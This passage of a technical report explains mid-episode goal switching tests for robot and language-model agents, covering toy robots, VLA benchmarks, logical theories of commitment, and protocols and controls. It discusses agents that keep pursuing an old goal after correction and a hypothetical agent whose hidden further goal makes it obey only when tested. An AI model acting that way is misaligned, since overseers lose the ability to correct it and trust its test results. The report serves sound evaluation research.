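# Mid-episode goal switching as a test of ongoing goal tracking in agents

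## Goal inputs and what a change partway through can reveal

Mid-episode goal switching is a test for artificial agents that take their goal as an input. An experimenter gives the agent a goal, replaces the goal while the agent is still acting, and records what happens next. The goal can be a target position, a symbol or a written instruction. The agents include players in simulated games, robot arms and programs built on language models.

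An agent that continues its old task after its goal input changes mid-episode sometimes does so because it has stored the old goal internally. But it may also continue because it is already in front of the old target, because it still has a few queued actions to carry out, or because its training data included no examples of changing course. Most of the work in interpreting the result is distinguishing these explanations, which requires some terminology.

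### Episodes, policies and goal inputs

An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from a starting state until the agent succeeds or reaches a time limit. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents to play games in XLand, a simulated 3D world where an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

A policy is the learned rule that picks the agent's actions. For an agent with a goal input and no memory, the usual notation is

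π(a | s, g)

which reads: the probability that policy π picks action a, given state s and goal g. An action is a single move, such as a step east or a small turn of a joint. The state s is what the agent observes at this moment, for instance a camera image or its position on a map. The goal input g is the part of the agent's input that states what it is to achieve.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. The goal g is three coordinates that specify where the box or puck should end up. The policy receives g again at every step, so the formula allows g to change between steps, but in training the goal "stays fixed for the whole episode". The XLand agents also trained with a single goal per episode.

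Andrychowicz and colleagues also note that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how its environment works, and they use this to replay old episodes with new goals. In a switch test, the experimenter can therefore replace g and leave everything else as it was, including the positions of the box and the arm. If the agent's average behavior over repeated runs then differs from its average behavior when g is left unchanged, the change in g caused the difference.

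Many agents also have memory, which here means anything a policy carries between steps. It may be the hidden state of a recurrent neural network (a set of numbers that the network passes forward from each step to the next), cached context, or a written record. The formula gains a term:

π(a | s, g, m)

where m is the content of memory at that step. An XLand agent sees only a first-person view, so it needs m to find its way back to an object that has gone out of sight. But m can also hold a trace of an old goal.

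Suppose the goal changes from A to B at some step, called the switch point. From then on, a memoryless policy receives the state s and the goal B, but not A. If the agent keeps heading for A, the cause must be s and what training taught the policy to do in such states. If the policy also receives a memory m, then m is another possible cause.

### Three robots on a line

A hypothetical robot starts at position 0 on a line, with target A five steps east at +5 and target B five steps west at −5. We could build this robot in three versions.

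The *reader* checks the goal input at every step and moves toward whatever it shows. The *storer* checks the goal input only at the start, copies it into memory, and moves toward the copy from then on. The *habit-follower* uses the goal input only at position 0, to choose a direction. Everywhere else it uses only its position, stepping east if it is east of the start and west if it is west. At those positions, position alone predicted the right move in training, since a robot at +3, for example, was always on its way to A.

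All three robots reach either goal in five steps. However many trials a tester ran with either goal, the tester could not tell from the perfect scores which robot was which. While the goal stays fixed, the goal input, the stored copy and the position along the route all lead to the same action, so success is equally good evidence that a robot is using any one of them.

In the switch test, the robot sets off for A, and the goal changes to B after three steps, when the robot is at +3. The reader turns round and reaches B eight steps later. The storer and the habit-follower both walk on to A, so the switch alone does not distinguish them. A memory-cleared control does, by starting the robot at +3 with its memory blank and B as the goal from the outset. The storer then copies B and walks west, while the habit-follower still walks east.

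| Robot | A throughout | B throughout | A, then B at +3 | B given at +3, memory blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | reaches A | reaches B | turns, reaches B | reaches B |
| Storer | reaches A | reaches B | goes on to A | reaches B |
| Habit-follower | reaches A | reaches B | goes on to A | goes on to A |

Only the storer has something that can properly be called a persistent goal, because it carries information about A from step to step, and that information guides its actions whatever the goal input now shows. On the switch test, the habit-follower appears just as committed to A, even though it carries no such information.

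Real agents respond to a switch in three broad ways. An agent *redirects* when it drops A and goes for B, *finishes* when it carries the old task through to A, and *stalls* when it stops or wanders and achieves neither. None of the robots on the line stalls, but physical and simulated arms do. *SwitchVLA* (2025), which interrupts a robot's "Task A" with an instruction for "Task B", lists an unexpected halt among its failure conditions, along with non-compliance with the new instruction and clumsiness such as dropping the object. Many runs fall between the three responses, which makes them hard to score.

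### A goal that people can inspect and change

Mid-episode goal switching matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An explicit goal input is appealing partly because it lets people look up an agent's objective and correct it in one place. Both uses depend on the input still controlling the agent's behavior after the agent has started a task.

The storer's goal input shows B while the robot walks to A, so a supervisor who reads the input gets the wrong goal, and editing it changes nothing until the next episode. Erasing the storer's memory fixes the problem, but this does nothing for the habit-follower, which needs different training to change what it learned to do at +3.

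(Some carrying-on is perfectly sensible, of course. A robot with a full cup in its gripper should put the cup down before it turns to anything else.)

Roboticists have raised the same worry as a practical problem. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that is moving to close an oven when the user asks it to put a bowl in the sink. The robot may well close the oven anyway, even though it can do either task when asked separately. They object that users can control such a robot at very few moments.

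### Robots that take written instructions

Much of the evidence on switching comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. The instruction is the goal input, g. *RT-2* (2023), an early example, took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on robot data, with the robot's actions written as text tokens. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, reserves the name for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

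Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) used chunks to teach a pair of cheap arms tasks like slotting a battery into a remote control, on the reasoning that small errors compound with each decision, so making only one decision per k actions should reduce the compounding.

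*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) distinguishes the number of actions that a policy predicts from the number that the robot executes before the next prediction, and notes that the policy is less responsive to new information when the robot executes more actions between predictions. This applies to a changed goal too. A robot that executes 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions a second can spend up to half a second pursuing the old goal, so even a policy that follows its goal input faithfully may briefly seem to ignore the change.

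Two simulators are the main test beds. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) groups 130 robot-arm tasks into four suites, and each task comes with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. The LIBERO-Goal suite suits switch tests best because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same places and differ only in the goal.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks, and defines 34 tasks on it. Its standard evaluation gives up to five instructions in a row, so the goal input changes within a run, but only between tasks. The simulator can also return to any recorded frame, so a researcher could give B from the exact state in which a switch took place.

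*DeRail* (2026) adapts both simulators for switch tests. It notes that evaluations usually fix one instruction at the start of each episode and check whether the robot completes that task. Its own protocol starts with a source instruction (goal A) and changes it to a target instruction (goal B) at a switching step (the switch point).

### What a high score can hide

Real robots can resemble the habit-follower. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that most VLAs exceed 95% success on LIBERO. When its experimenters replaced a bottle of salad dressing in the scene with alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, the robot grasped the soup. *LIBERO-PRO* takes this as a sign that the policy replays a familiar movement. That is plausible, but with the dressing gone, the robot had little else to grasp.

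Altering or removing the instruction itself is more informative. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) blanked out the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of the VLA OpenVLA. The success rate barely changed on the suite whose tasks differ by object, and the paper concluded that the model in practice ignores language and acts on vision alone.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that verdict too sweeping. Its experimenters gave the policy a fluent but wrong instruction, kept scoring it on the original task, and computed

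language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

If a policy succeeds 96% of the time with the right instruction and 94% with the wrong one, the share of its success that depends on the instruction is about 2%. OpenVLA-OFT's share is about 2% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies which of the ten objectives is current, so the policy has to use it. The original OpenVLA needs the instruction for 97–100% of its success on every suite.

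The two studies do not fully agree, since *LIBERO-Plus* reports a large drop from blank instructions only on the suite of long tasks. Blank and wrong instructions are different interventions, and the language share is an upper bound because a wrong instruction can also make the robot do something else. For LIBERO-Goal, though, the higher estimate of language reliance is more plausible, because it seems unlikely that a policy with no instruction could keep picking the right one of ten objectives in an identical scene.

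*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes how VLAs tend to ignore an instruction that has little support in the training data for a given scene. Instead, they tend to fall back on the behaviour they learned best in that scene and select objects that were common in training.

A language share of 100% shows that the instruction matters at some point in the episode, but not that it matters throughout. Of the robots on the line, the habit-follower walks the wrong way every time it is given the wrong goal at position 0. Its language share is 100%, even though the goal has no effect on its movement after the first step.

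Chen and colleagues tested the later part of the episode directly by changing the instruction at sampled points. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds more than 90% of the time when the instruction stays the same, but it completed the new task in about 25% of trials after a change. Two other VLAs, MolmoAct and π0.5, managed roughly 30% and 40%. The OpenVLA-OFT figures come from separate studies, whose trained versions of the model may differ. Still, together they show that the policy needs the instruction at the start and mostly fails to follow later changes to it. That rules out the reader but leaves open whether such a robot is closer to the storer or to the habit-follower.

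## What a persistent goal is, and where a first goal can survive

The storer and the habit-follower make exactly the same moves after a switch but differ in what produces them. A definition of a persistent goal helps to state that difference. Logicians working on AI wrote an influential one in 1990, and it suits instructed robots rather well.

### What releases an agent from a goal

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed an intention as a choice that the agent sticks to, and they made the sticking exact by stating when the agent can drop its goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a compact version of the definition, slightly different from the original. An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, if:

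1. x believes that p is false now;
2. x has the goal that p will be true at some point;
3. x keeps that goal until x believes that p is true, or that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Without q, the agent can drop its goal only if it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Levesque and colleagues describe such an agent as "fanatically" committed. Suppose the robot is closing an oven when its user asks it to put a bowl in the sink. If the robot is fanatically committed to closing the oven, it keeps that goal despite the new instruction, because the request neither closes the door nor makes it impossible to close.

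A persistent goal that includes q is *relativised*. Usually q is another goal that p serves. Someone driving to the shop for milk can turn round if they learn by phone that there is milk in the fridge, because the trip no longer has a point.

For an instructed agent, the obvious q is the instruction. The robot keeps trying to close the oven as long as its goal input specifies that task, even if the door sticks or a bowl comes into view. Once the instruction changes, the robot no longer has a reason to close the oven and can turn to the bowl. Cohen and Levesque apply the same idea to interactions between agents, where one agent's intention can depend on what it believes another agent intends.

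Condition 3 depends on what the agent believes. The storer reads its goal input only at the start of the episode, so it never learns that the reason for its goal is gone. It could have a properly relativised goal and still walk to A. Making it read its input more often would fix this without changing its commitment.

Whether q stays true after the switch also depends on how it is worded. "The user told me to close the oven" stays true whatever the user says later. "The current instruction is to close the oven" becomes false at the switch point. "The user wants the oven closed" may or may not remain true, because someone who asks for the bowl may well want the oven closed too.

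van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, treat this sort of case formally. In their logic, intentions rest on assumptions, namely the preconditions of the intended actions, and intentions and beliefs stay coherent as long as nothing violates those assumptions. Putting a bowl in the sink does not usually stop anyone from closing an oven. A robot could therefore coherently intend both, and finish with the oven first. This is a mistake only if the new instruction replaces the old one, as it does in a switch test. (A user calling across the kitchen may not have made that clear.)

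The definition also has a gap. If the agent comes to believe that p is impossible, it has to drop the goal, because the logic requires goals to be consistent with beliefs. If it comes to believe that p is true, condition 1 fails and the persistent goal ends. But if it comes to believe that q is false, it is free to drop the goal and also free to keep it. A robot that reads the new instruction, understands it and closes the oven anyway still satisfies all three conditions until the door shuts. A well-behaved instructed agent therefore needs a stricter rule that it *must* drop A when it believes that B has replaced A.

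### Commitment between two parties

Levesque and colleagues were mainly interested in teams. In their example of a convoy, one driver leads another until the second driver knows the way home. If each could drop the plan based only on their own beliefs, the follower might stop with car trouble and the leader might drive on, assuming that the follower now knows the way. To prevent this, their definition of a joint goal keeps both parties bound until they *mutually* believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted. Mutual belief means roughly that each believes it, knows that the other does, and so on.

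A user and a robot are a team of two in this sense. If the user types a new instruction and the robot displays it, they reach mutual belief with almost no extra effort. If the robot half-hears something that might be a new instruction, it has good reason to stay still and ask before letting go of the oven door. An observer who measures only movement would record that pause as a stall or a slow response.

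### How agents differ in their commitment

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) define several commitment strategies for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A *blind* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it stops believing success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while the intended outcome is still one of its goals. They match fanatical commitment to the single-minded agent and relativised commitment to the open-minded one, provided in both cases that the agent's beliefs are true.

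| Strategy | Instruction changes from A to B | Someone takes A's object away, and the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | carries on with A | carries on with A |
| Single-minded | carries on with A | drops A |
| Open-minded | drops A, if the instruction was its reason for having A as a goal | drops A |

Removing the object can distinguish a blind agent from a single-minded one, which a switch test cannot do. The difference matters in practice because a blind agent may keep reaching around an empty shelf until the time limit.

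These strategies specify when an agent should drop its goal, but not how often it should check whether to do so. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested the effect of checking more or less often in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and vanish and the agent scores by reaching them in time. A *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time deliberating, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

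A robot that executes 25 queued actions before it consults its policy again is bold for the length of the queue. Its goal may be properly relativised to the instruction, but it won't act on a changed instruction until the queue is empty. Its residual pursuit (behaviour that still serves the old goal A and is not needed for the new goal B) should therefore end when the queue does.

The argument for boldness is that reconsidering can be slow when it means working out a new plan. Comparing the current instruction with the previous one takes almost no time, so a robot could do that at every step and replan only when the instruction has changed. The Tileworld results therefore support planning rarely, but they give little reason to read the goal input rarely.

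### A definition that a test can use

The logical definition describes an agent in terms of beliefs and goals, which we can't read directly from a neural network, so switch tests need a definition closer to behaviour. A *persistent goal state* is information about a goal that the agent carries from step to step and that guides its actions, regardless of the current goal input.

Each part of this definition rules something out. A log file that records "goal: close the oven" contains information about the goal, but if the agent never reads it, it has no effect on what the agent does. An arm already stretched towards the oven affects what happens next, but its position is a fact about the scene that anyone could set by hand.

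The steering part can be written as a comparison. Let F(s, g, m) be the probability that the policy picks an action that serves A and is not needed for B, given state s, goal input g and memory m. Let m_A be the agent's memory at the switch point, after a spell of pursuing A, and let m_0 be a blank memory. Then the effect of memory on pursuit of A is

F(s, B, m_A) − F(s, B, m_0)

with the same state and the same goal input, B, on both sides. For the storer at +3 this comes to 1 − 0 = 1, because it walks east with its old memory and west with a blank one. For the habit-follower it is 1 − 1 = 0, since it walks east either way. For the reader it is 0 − 0 = 0.

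A positive difference is necessary but not quite sufficient, because memory holds more than goals. An agent that has seen where A is, but not yet where B is, might drift towards A simply because that is the only part of the room it remembers. A better comparison replaces the blank memory with the memory of an agent that took the same route and saw the same things while pursuing a different goal. If the difference remains, the memory contains a trace of the goal itself.

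### Five carriers of the first goal

After the switch point, the goal input no longer contains A. If the agent still pursues A, something else must be preserving that goal. The kitchen robot can illustrate the five main candidates.

A first goal can survive in the agent's memory. The robot's policy is a recurrent network. While the instruction is "close the oven", the network's hidden state settles into a pattern associated with closing ovens. The new instruction shifts this pattern only a little at each step, so the robot keeps reaching for the door for a while.

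A first goal can survive in a **written record**. The robot keeps a plain-text to-do list with the entry "close the oven: in progress" and rereads it before each move. The user changes the instruction, but nobody updates the list, so the old entry remains. The list is also memory in the broad sense of anything a policy carries between steps, but it deserves separate treatment because people can read it and cross out the entry.

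**Queued actions or a plan.** A robot may have worked out its next 25 movements and be executing them without consulting its policy. The queue stores the movements but not their purpose. If a draught blows the oven door shut, the arm still pushes the closed door. An agent with a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense would stop once it noticed that the door was shut. A plan made of subgoals ("reach the handle, then push until it clicks") is closer to a stored goal, because an agent can check whether each subgoal has been met.

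**The physical situation.** The robot's gripper is on the oven door. In every training demonstration that included this view, the door closed next. The policy has no memory and no queue of goals. It receives the camera image and the words "put the bowl in the sink", but it still pushes the door. The first goal survives only in the position of the arm, which the robot reached while following the earlier instruction. Experiments on memoryless robot policies, covered in a later section, suggest that this happens often.

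A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during an episode. If a robot's training data contained a thousand demonstrations of closing ovens and twenty of moving bowls, the robot would tend to close the oven whenever an instruction was unclear. It would do this from anywhere in the kitchen, even if its first instruction had been to turn on a tap.

The situation and the weights are easy to confuse, because training also stores scene-specific habits in the weights. They differ in what triggers the behaviour. A habit of pushing the door requires the gripper to be near the door, whereas a general bias towards ovens does not. Reversing the order of the goals helps to tell them apart. A robot with a general bias towards ovens should switch easily from the bowl to the oven but badly from the oven to the bowl. A robot with scene-specific habits should have trouble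 in both directions, as long as each goal has a familiar final approach.

A switch test is meant to measure what the agent has kept from the A phase of the current episode, so it makes sense to reserve the term "persistent goal state" for what the agent stored during that phase. This excludes a preference built into the weights, which was there before anyone gave the robot its first goal and would have had the same effect if nobody had. Such a preference does resemble a persistent goal, because it is inside the agent, lasts from step to step, and influences behaviour whatever the goal input shows. For someone who wants the robot to leave the oven alone, it may even be the worst of the five, because clearing the memory doesn't affect it and it is present in every episode.

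Several carriers can also hold a goal at once. A robot may have "oven" in its hidden state and its gripper on the oven door, either of which would be enough to make it continue the oven task. Clearing the hidden state would then not change the robot's behavior, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the hidden state never held the goal.

### From continued pursuit to a stored goal

People who watch a robot close the oven after they have asked for the bowl tend to reason as follows:

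1. The goal input now shows B.
2. The agent still pursues A.
3. Only a goal stored inside the agent could explain this.
4. So the agent has stored A.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is usually safe to assume, but the experimenter's log may show B at a step where the robot was working through its queue and the policy received no input.

Premise 2 needs behaviour that serves A and that B does not call for. If the sink is behind the oven, a robot that moves towards the oven may be on its way to the sink. A robot that puts down whatever it was holding is tidying up before B. Even when the behaviour serves only A, "pursues" is a risky word because it partly suggests that a goal is producing the behaviour, which the argument is supposed to establish.

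Premise 3 is false as stated. A queue, a familiar scene or an unbalanced training set can each produce the same behaviour with no trace of A in the agent's memory. The premise is always false for a policy without memory, which cannot retain A once the input has changed.

The thought experiment in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes a similar point about goals in general. A robot fires a laser at anything that registers as blue on its camera. People watching it would naturally conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. Then someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, and the robot starts shooting at yellow things. It does nothing to correct for the lens, because its program contains only a rule to fire when the camera registers blue. But a robot with human-level intelligence and the goal of minimising blue would notice that it was failing.

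A fixed reaction can perhaps produce rigid persistence, so premise 3 could instead require the agent to overcome obstacles to reach A, but even that wouldn't show that the agent has stored A as a goal. Suppose someone nudges the robot's arm away from the oven after the switch, and the arm comes back and closes the door. This rules out a blind queue of movements, but the physical situation could still explain the behavior. A memoryless policy chooses each movement from the current camera image, and if its training included recoveries from near misses, it will steer back to the door from anywhere nearby. The robot is then aiming at the door in a perfectly good sense, even though it has not stored the instruction to close it.

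A weaker defence drops "only" and treats continued pursuit as evidence of a stored goal. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. Suppose a tester initially assigns a probability of 1/3 each to the robot being a reader, a storer or a habit-follower. The robot then carries on to A, which a storer or a habit-follower would always do and a reader never would. The tester should now rule out the reader and raise the probability of each of the others to 1/2. The odds between the storer and the habit-follower are still even, and a hundred more runs of the same test would not change them. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a condition under which they behave differently, such as the same physical state with the memory cleared.

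### From a prompt turn to no stored goal

Some kinds of persistent goal give way to a new input, so a tester can't conclude that an agent has no persistent goal just because it turns to B as soon as the goal changes.

A *copier* is like the storer, except that it checks its goal input at every step. Whenever the input shows a goal, the copier writes it into memory over the previous one, and it always acts on the stored copy. An ordinary switch test can't distinguish it from the reader, but the two behave differently when the input goes blank. The reader stops because it has no goal to follow. The copier goes on to B, the last goal it stored, so a supervisor can't stop the robot by deleting the instruction. For as long as the input stays blank, the stored copy meets the definition of a persistent goal state.

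An agent may also set the old goal aside without erasing it. For example, the robot might promptly put the bowl in the sink, then go back and close the oven. Most people would find this helpful, but not if they had changed the goal because a child was standing next to the oven door. This robot would still get full marks on a test that ends the episode as soon as the agent achieves B.

The hardest case is an agent with a further goal that is best served by doing whatever the input currently shows. For example, a delivery robot might have the standing goal of finishing the week with a high customer rating. Each delivery is a subgoal relative to the rating, as the logical definition allows. When a customer changes the address, the robot turns round immediately because that is how to get a good rating, and it keeps no trace of the old address. The goal of a high rating persists throughout, but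 the switch doesn't test it. The test would reveal that goal only if following the instruction didn't help the robot earn the rating, for example if a customer who couldn't give ratings changed the address.

Even the ideal instructed agent is a counterexample of this kind. It drops A when the instruction changes because it has a standing goal to carry out the current instruction, and that goal must survive every switch. We would expect the same quick switch from this agent, the rating-seeker and the plain reader, which has no standing goal and simply maps its input to actions.

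A defender of switch tests can reply that testers can change the goal several times in an episode, early and late, in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar objects. Blanking the input exposes the copier, and letting the episode run on after B exposes the robot that goes back to the oven. Testers can also arrange cases in which obeying gains the agent nothing, which should expose some agents that obey for the sake of something else. Each variation rules out some possibilities, so an agent that redirects promptly in all of them is much more likely to be tracking its current goal than one that has passed a single test.

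This reply is right about settings like the ones tested. If an agent fails to redirect with probability f in each independent run, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 300 clean runs and f = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a tester can be fairly confident that the true failure rate in such settings is below 1%. The calculation doesn't cover other settings. For any finite list of tests, one can describe a further goal that an agent would serve by obeying in every test and doing something else elsewhere. Testers can reasonably ignore goals so contrived that no plausible training would produce them. But the rating-seeker's goal is not contrived, and to catch it a tester has to think of ratings before designing the test.

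## How a switch is run and scored

A switch test needs two tasks that the agent can already do separately. If a robot can't put a bowl in the sink when that is its only instruction, its failure to do so after a switch isn't evidence that it is still pursuing the earlier goal.

### Choosing the tasks and the switch point

Chen and colleagues state the competence requirement formally. For every task k, the policy must satisfy

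Pr[P_k(s) ≥ α] ≥ 1 − δ

where s is a random state from the demonstrations of k, P_k(s) is the probability that the policy completes k from s when instructed to, and α and δ are thresholds. With α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the policy has to succeed at least 90% of the time from at least 95% of those states.

Their trials in a real kitchen show why a score after a switch should be compared with the score on the new instruction alone. Before any training in that kitchen, the VLA π0.5 never closed the oven, even when that was its only instruction. It also scored 0% when the instruction changed from putting a bowl on the shelf to closing the oven, but that could just be because it had trouble with ovens. After training on demonstrations from the kitchen, it closed the oven in every ordinary run but in only 40% of runs after the same switch, a drop that needs another explanation.

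Chen and colleagues attribute a competent policy's failures after a switch to limited *steerability*, meaning how well a policy responds to new instructions from any state. This is fair if steerability includes coping with unfamiliar positions. The competence requirement only covers states on a task's usual route, and a robot with its gripper on the oven door is not on the usual route to the bowl. It may fail because it has never started from there, even if it has dropped the old goal.

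The two tasks also need to share a scene. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imagining Recovery* that if each task has its own scene, changing the task either leaves the robot in a scene where the new instruction doesn't apply or changes the scene along with the instruction. They therefore built a single simulated tabletop with four coloured cubes and two bins, where a robot arm can pick, push, pull, place and stack.

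Switching from task A to task B is a different test from switching from B to A, so n tasks give n(n − 1) ordered pairs. When each task was run separately, the policy in *SwitchVLA* succeeded in 100% of runs at both turning on a stove and putting a wine bottle on a cabinet. When the instruction changed while the robot was in contact with an object, the policy completed 92% of switches from the bottle to the stove but only 33% from the stove to the bottle.

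The choice of pairs can matter even more than the direction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three VLAs never managed to switch from placing one cube in a bin to placing a different cube in the other bin, but they managed 85–91% of switches from placing a cube to pushing it. A tester could therefore change the average a lot by including more pairs of one kind.

The switch point should depend on how far the agent has got with A, since agents work at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues set it at

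switch step = max(8, ⌊f × M⌋)

where M is the smallest number of steps in which that policy completed A over 20 undisturbed runs, f is 0.30, 0.55 or 0.75, and the brackets round down. One of their policies, GR00T N1.7, could push a cube in 42 steps, while π0 needed at least 61. A switch at step 30 would catch the first at 71% of its fastest run and the second at 49%. Using the fastest run makes it unlikely that the agent finishes A before the switch, although a slow run will be less far along than f suggests.

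Progress can also be measured by events. *SwitchVLA* changes the instruction before the robot touches anything, while it is in contact with an object, or after it has done the main action of A. The advantage is that the robot is always in contact with an object at a mid-task switch. If the switch comes at 55% of the fastest time instead, some robots will have grasped the cube and others will still be reaching for it.

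At the switch point, the tester changes the goal input and leaves the scene alone. The tester also needs to decide in advance what to do with the actions already queued. They should let the queue run out to measure what a user would experience, or discard it, as *DeRail* does, to look for a stored goal.

The run then has to continue long enough for the agent to do B from wherever it is. If the limit is too short, an agent that finishes A before turning to B looks the same as one that never switches. *DeRail* allows 300 further actions in one simulator and 180 in the other. Zhang and colleagues cap most episodes at 600 steps but allow 1,200 when the robot has to switch from one pyramid of cubes to another, because the half-built first pyramid blocks the second.

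### Online and state-matched switching

In an *online* test, the agent pursues A from the start of the episode, and the tester changes the goal to B partway through. The agent's own actions produce the state at the switch point, as happens when a real user changes their mind. In a *state-matched* test, the tester prepares and saves a state that looks partway through A, then starts every agent from it with B as the goal. *DeRail* uses the online protocol for its LIBERO-Goal-Switch benchmark and the state-matched protocol for CALVIN-Custom-Switch.

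The online protocol makes it harder to compare agents. By step 20, a fast robot may have its fingers around the bottle while a slow one is still crossing the table, so the fast one has more to undo. *DeRail* treats this as a minor problem, which it is when comparing the same policy with and without a correction that starts only after the switch, as the paper mostly does. It is a bigger problem when ranking different policies.

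State-matched testing removes this problem because every agent starts with the same arm position and the same objects. But the saved states may be ones an agent would never reach by itself. *DeRail* creates these states by choosing points along a scripted path for A and solving for the joint angles that put the arm there, so a policy that usually approaches the block from another side starts in an unfamiliar position.

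A state-matched test can't detect a stored goal, because the agent never received goal A. Every run is in effect a control with memory cleared, so if the agent pursues A anyway, the cause must be the situation or the weights. In an ordinary online test, the agent reaches the switch in an A-like situation and with whatever it remembers of A, and a single success rate can't separate the effects of the situation and the memory.

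In a simulator, a tester can combine the protocols. The agent pursues A online up to the switch point, where the tester saves the simulator state and the agent's memory. The tester can then start as many continuations as needed from there: B with the memory intact, B with the memory blank, or A again. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so each continuation needs repeating. Chen and colleagues run each combination of state and instruction 10 times. With ten tasks, nine possible new tasks to switch to from each, and 20 sampled states per original task, that would come to 10 × 9 × 20 × 10 = 18,000 runs.

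Experimenters can't save and reload the state of a physical kitchen, so the nearest equivalent is to put the objects back in the same places for each condition. *DeRail* does this when it compares two versions of a policy on a real robot arm.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A throughout | The agent was never on course for A |
| B from the start | The agent can't do B |
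| A re-issued at the switch point | The interruption itself upset the agent |
| B from the same state, memory cleared | The situation and the weights explain the whole failure |
| Expert controller attempts B from the same state | B had become impossible, or too slow for the time limit |
| The reverse pair, B then A | The agent simply favours A |

Running A throughout also shows what the agent would have done without the switch. A tester needs this baseline to identify when the agent's behaviour first departs from the pursuit of A.

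Testers can easily leave out the control run, in which they re-issue instruction A at the switch point. The switch may involve discarding queued actions, clearing a cache and forcing the policy to predict a new chunk from an awkward position, and any of these could make a robot fumble under any instruction. If the robot also fails when A is re-issued, the tester can't attribute the failure to the change of goal. *DeRail* prepares 80 of these control runs for each stage of progress, with an instruction that matches the task the saved state came from, and excludes them from its switching scores.

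The memory-cleared control does the same job here as it did for the robots on the line, where it separated the storer from the habit-follower. (A later section describes a comparison of this kind for the XLand agents.)

The expert can be a scripted controller with access to exact positions, or a person operating the arm. Its run shows how hard B is from the state at the switch point for an agent that is certainly pursuing it. Suppose the robot is holding a full cup at that point, and the expert takes 200 steps to do B instead of the usual 120 because it has to put the cup down first. If the tested agent also takes 200 steps, the delay comes from the cup rather than from slowness to give up A.

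Reversing the pair tests for a general preference for A, but unequal results are hard to interpret. For *SwitchVLA*'s robot, moving from the cabinet to the stove may have been easier than moving from the stove to the bottle, which would produce the same asymmetry as a preference for stoves. Running the expert controller in both directions can help distinguish a difference in difficulty from a preference.

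### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented. A tester gives an agent with memory the goal B under three conditions and records what happens.

| Starting state | Memory | Completes B | Finishes A instead | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral start | Blank | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Partway through A | Cleared | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Partway through A | Kept from the A phase | 50% | 35% | 15% |

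The total loss from the switch is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The first two rows both have blank memory and differ only in the starting state, so the starting state accounts for 90 − 60 = 30 points. The last two rows have the same state and goal input and differ only in memory, so memory accounts for the other 60 − 50 = 10 points. Three quarters of the loss would therefore occur even in an agent that had never been given goal A, so the fall from 90% to 50% alone does not show that the agent persists in pursuing A.

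Starting from the A-state could still lower the agent's success rate on B for several reasons. If an expert controller completes B in 95% of runs from either starting state, the A-state does not make B much harder physically, and the likely cause is what the policy learned to do there in training. If the expert's success rate also drops by 30 points, the difficulty of the A-state explains the agent's loss without any bad habit learned in training.

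The other columns show that keeping the memory raises the rate of finishing A from 25% to 35%, while the rate of doing neither stays at 15%. The extra failures are therefore completions of A, as we would expect if the memory stored that goal. If they had all been stalls, the memory might only have confused the agent.

The 10 points are a net figure, because clearing the memory removes useful information along with any old goal. If a trace of A lowers the score by 15 points and knowing the layout of the room raises it by 5, the tester sees a difference of only 10.

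The two effects can also overlap. Suppose the tester adds a fourth condition, in which the agent starts from the neutral state with its memory from the A phase, and it completes B 70% of the time. Memory lowers the completion rate by 20 points from the neutral start, but by only 10 points partway through A, because the situation there already causes many of the failures that memory would have caused. A small memory effect at the switch point therefore doesn't show that the agent has only a weak trace of A.

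Detecting a difference this small takes many runs. With 100 independent runs per condition, a 95% confidence interval for the drop in success due to memory would extend from about −4 to 24 points, so the data would be consistent with no effect. With 400 runs per condition, it would extend from roughly 3 to 17 points. Many published tests on physical robots use 10 or 20 trials per condition, which is enough to detect a fall in success from 100% to 10% but not to attribute a tenth of the failures to memory.

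### Labelling what the agent did

The report has so far used *redirect*, *finish* and *stall* loosely. Two people watching the same video may well disagree about which term applies to a robot that drifts towards the old target, hesitates and then knocks something over, so they need a rule based on events they can both see.

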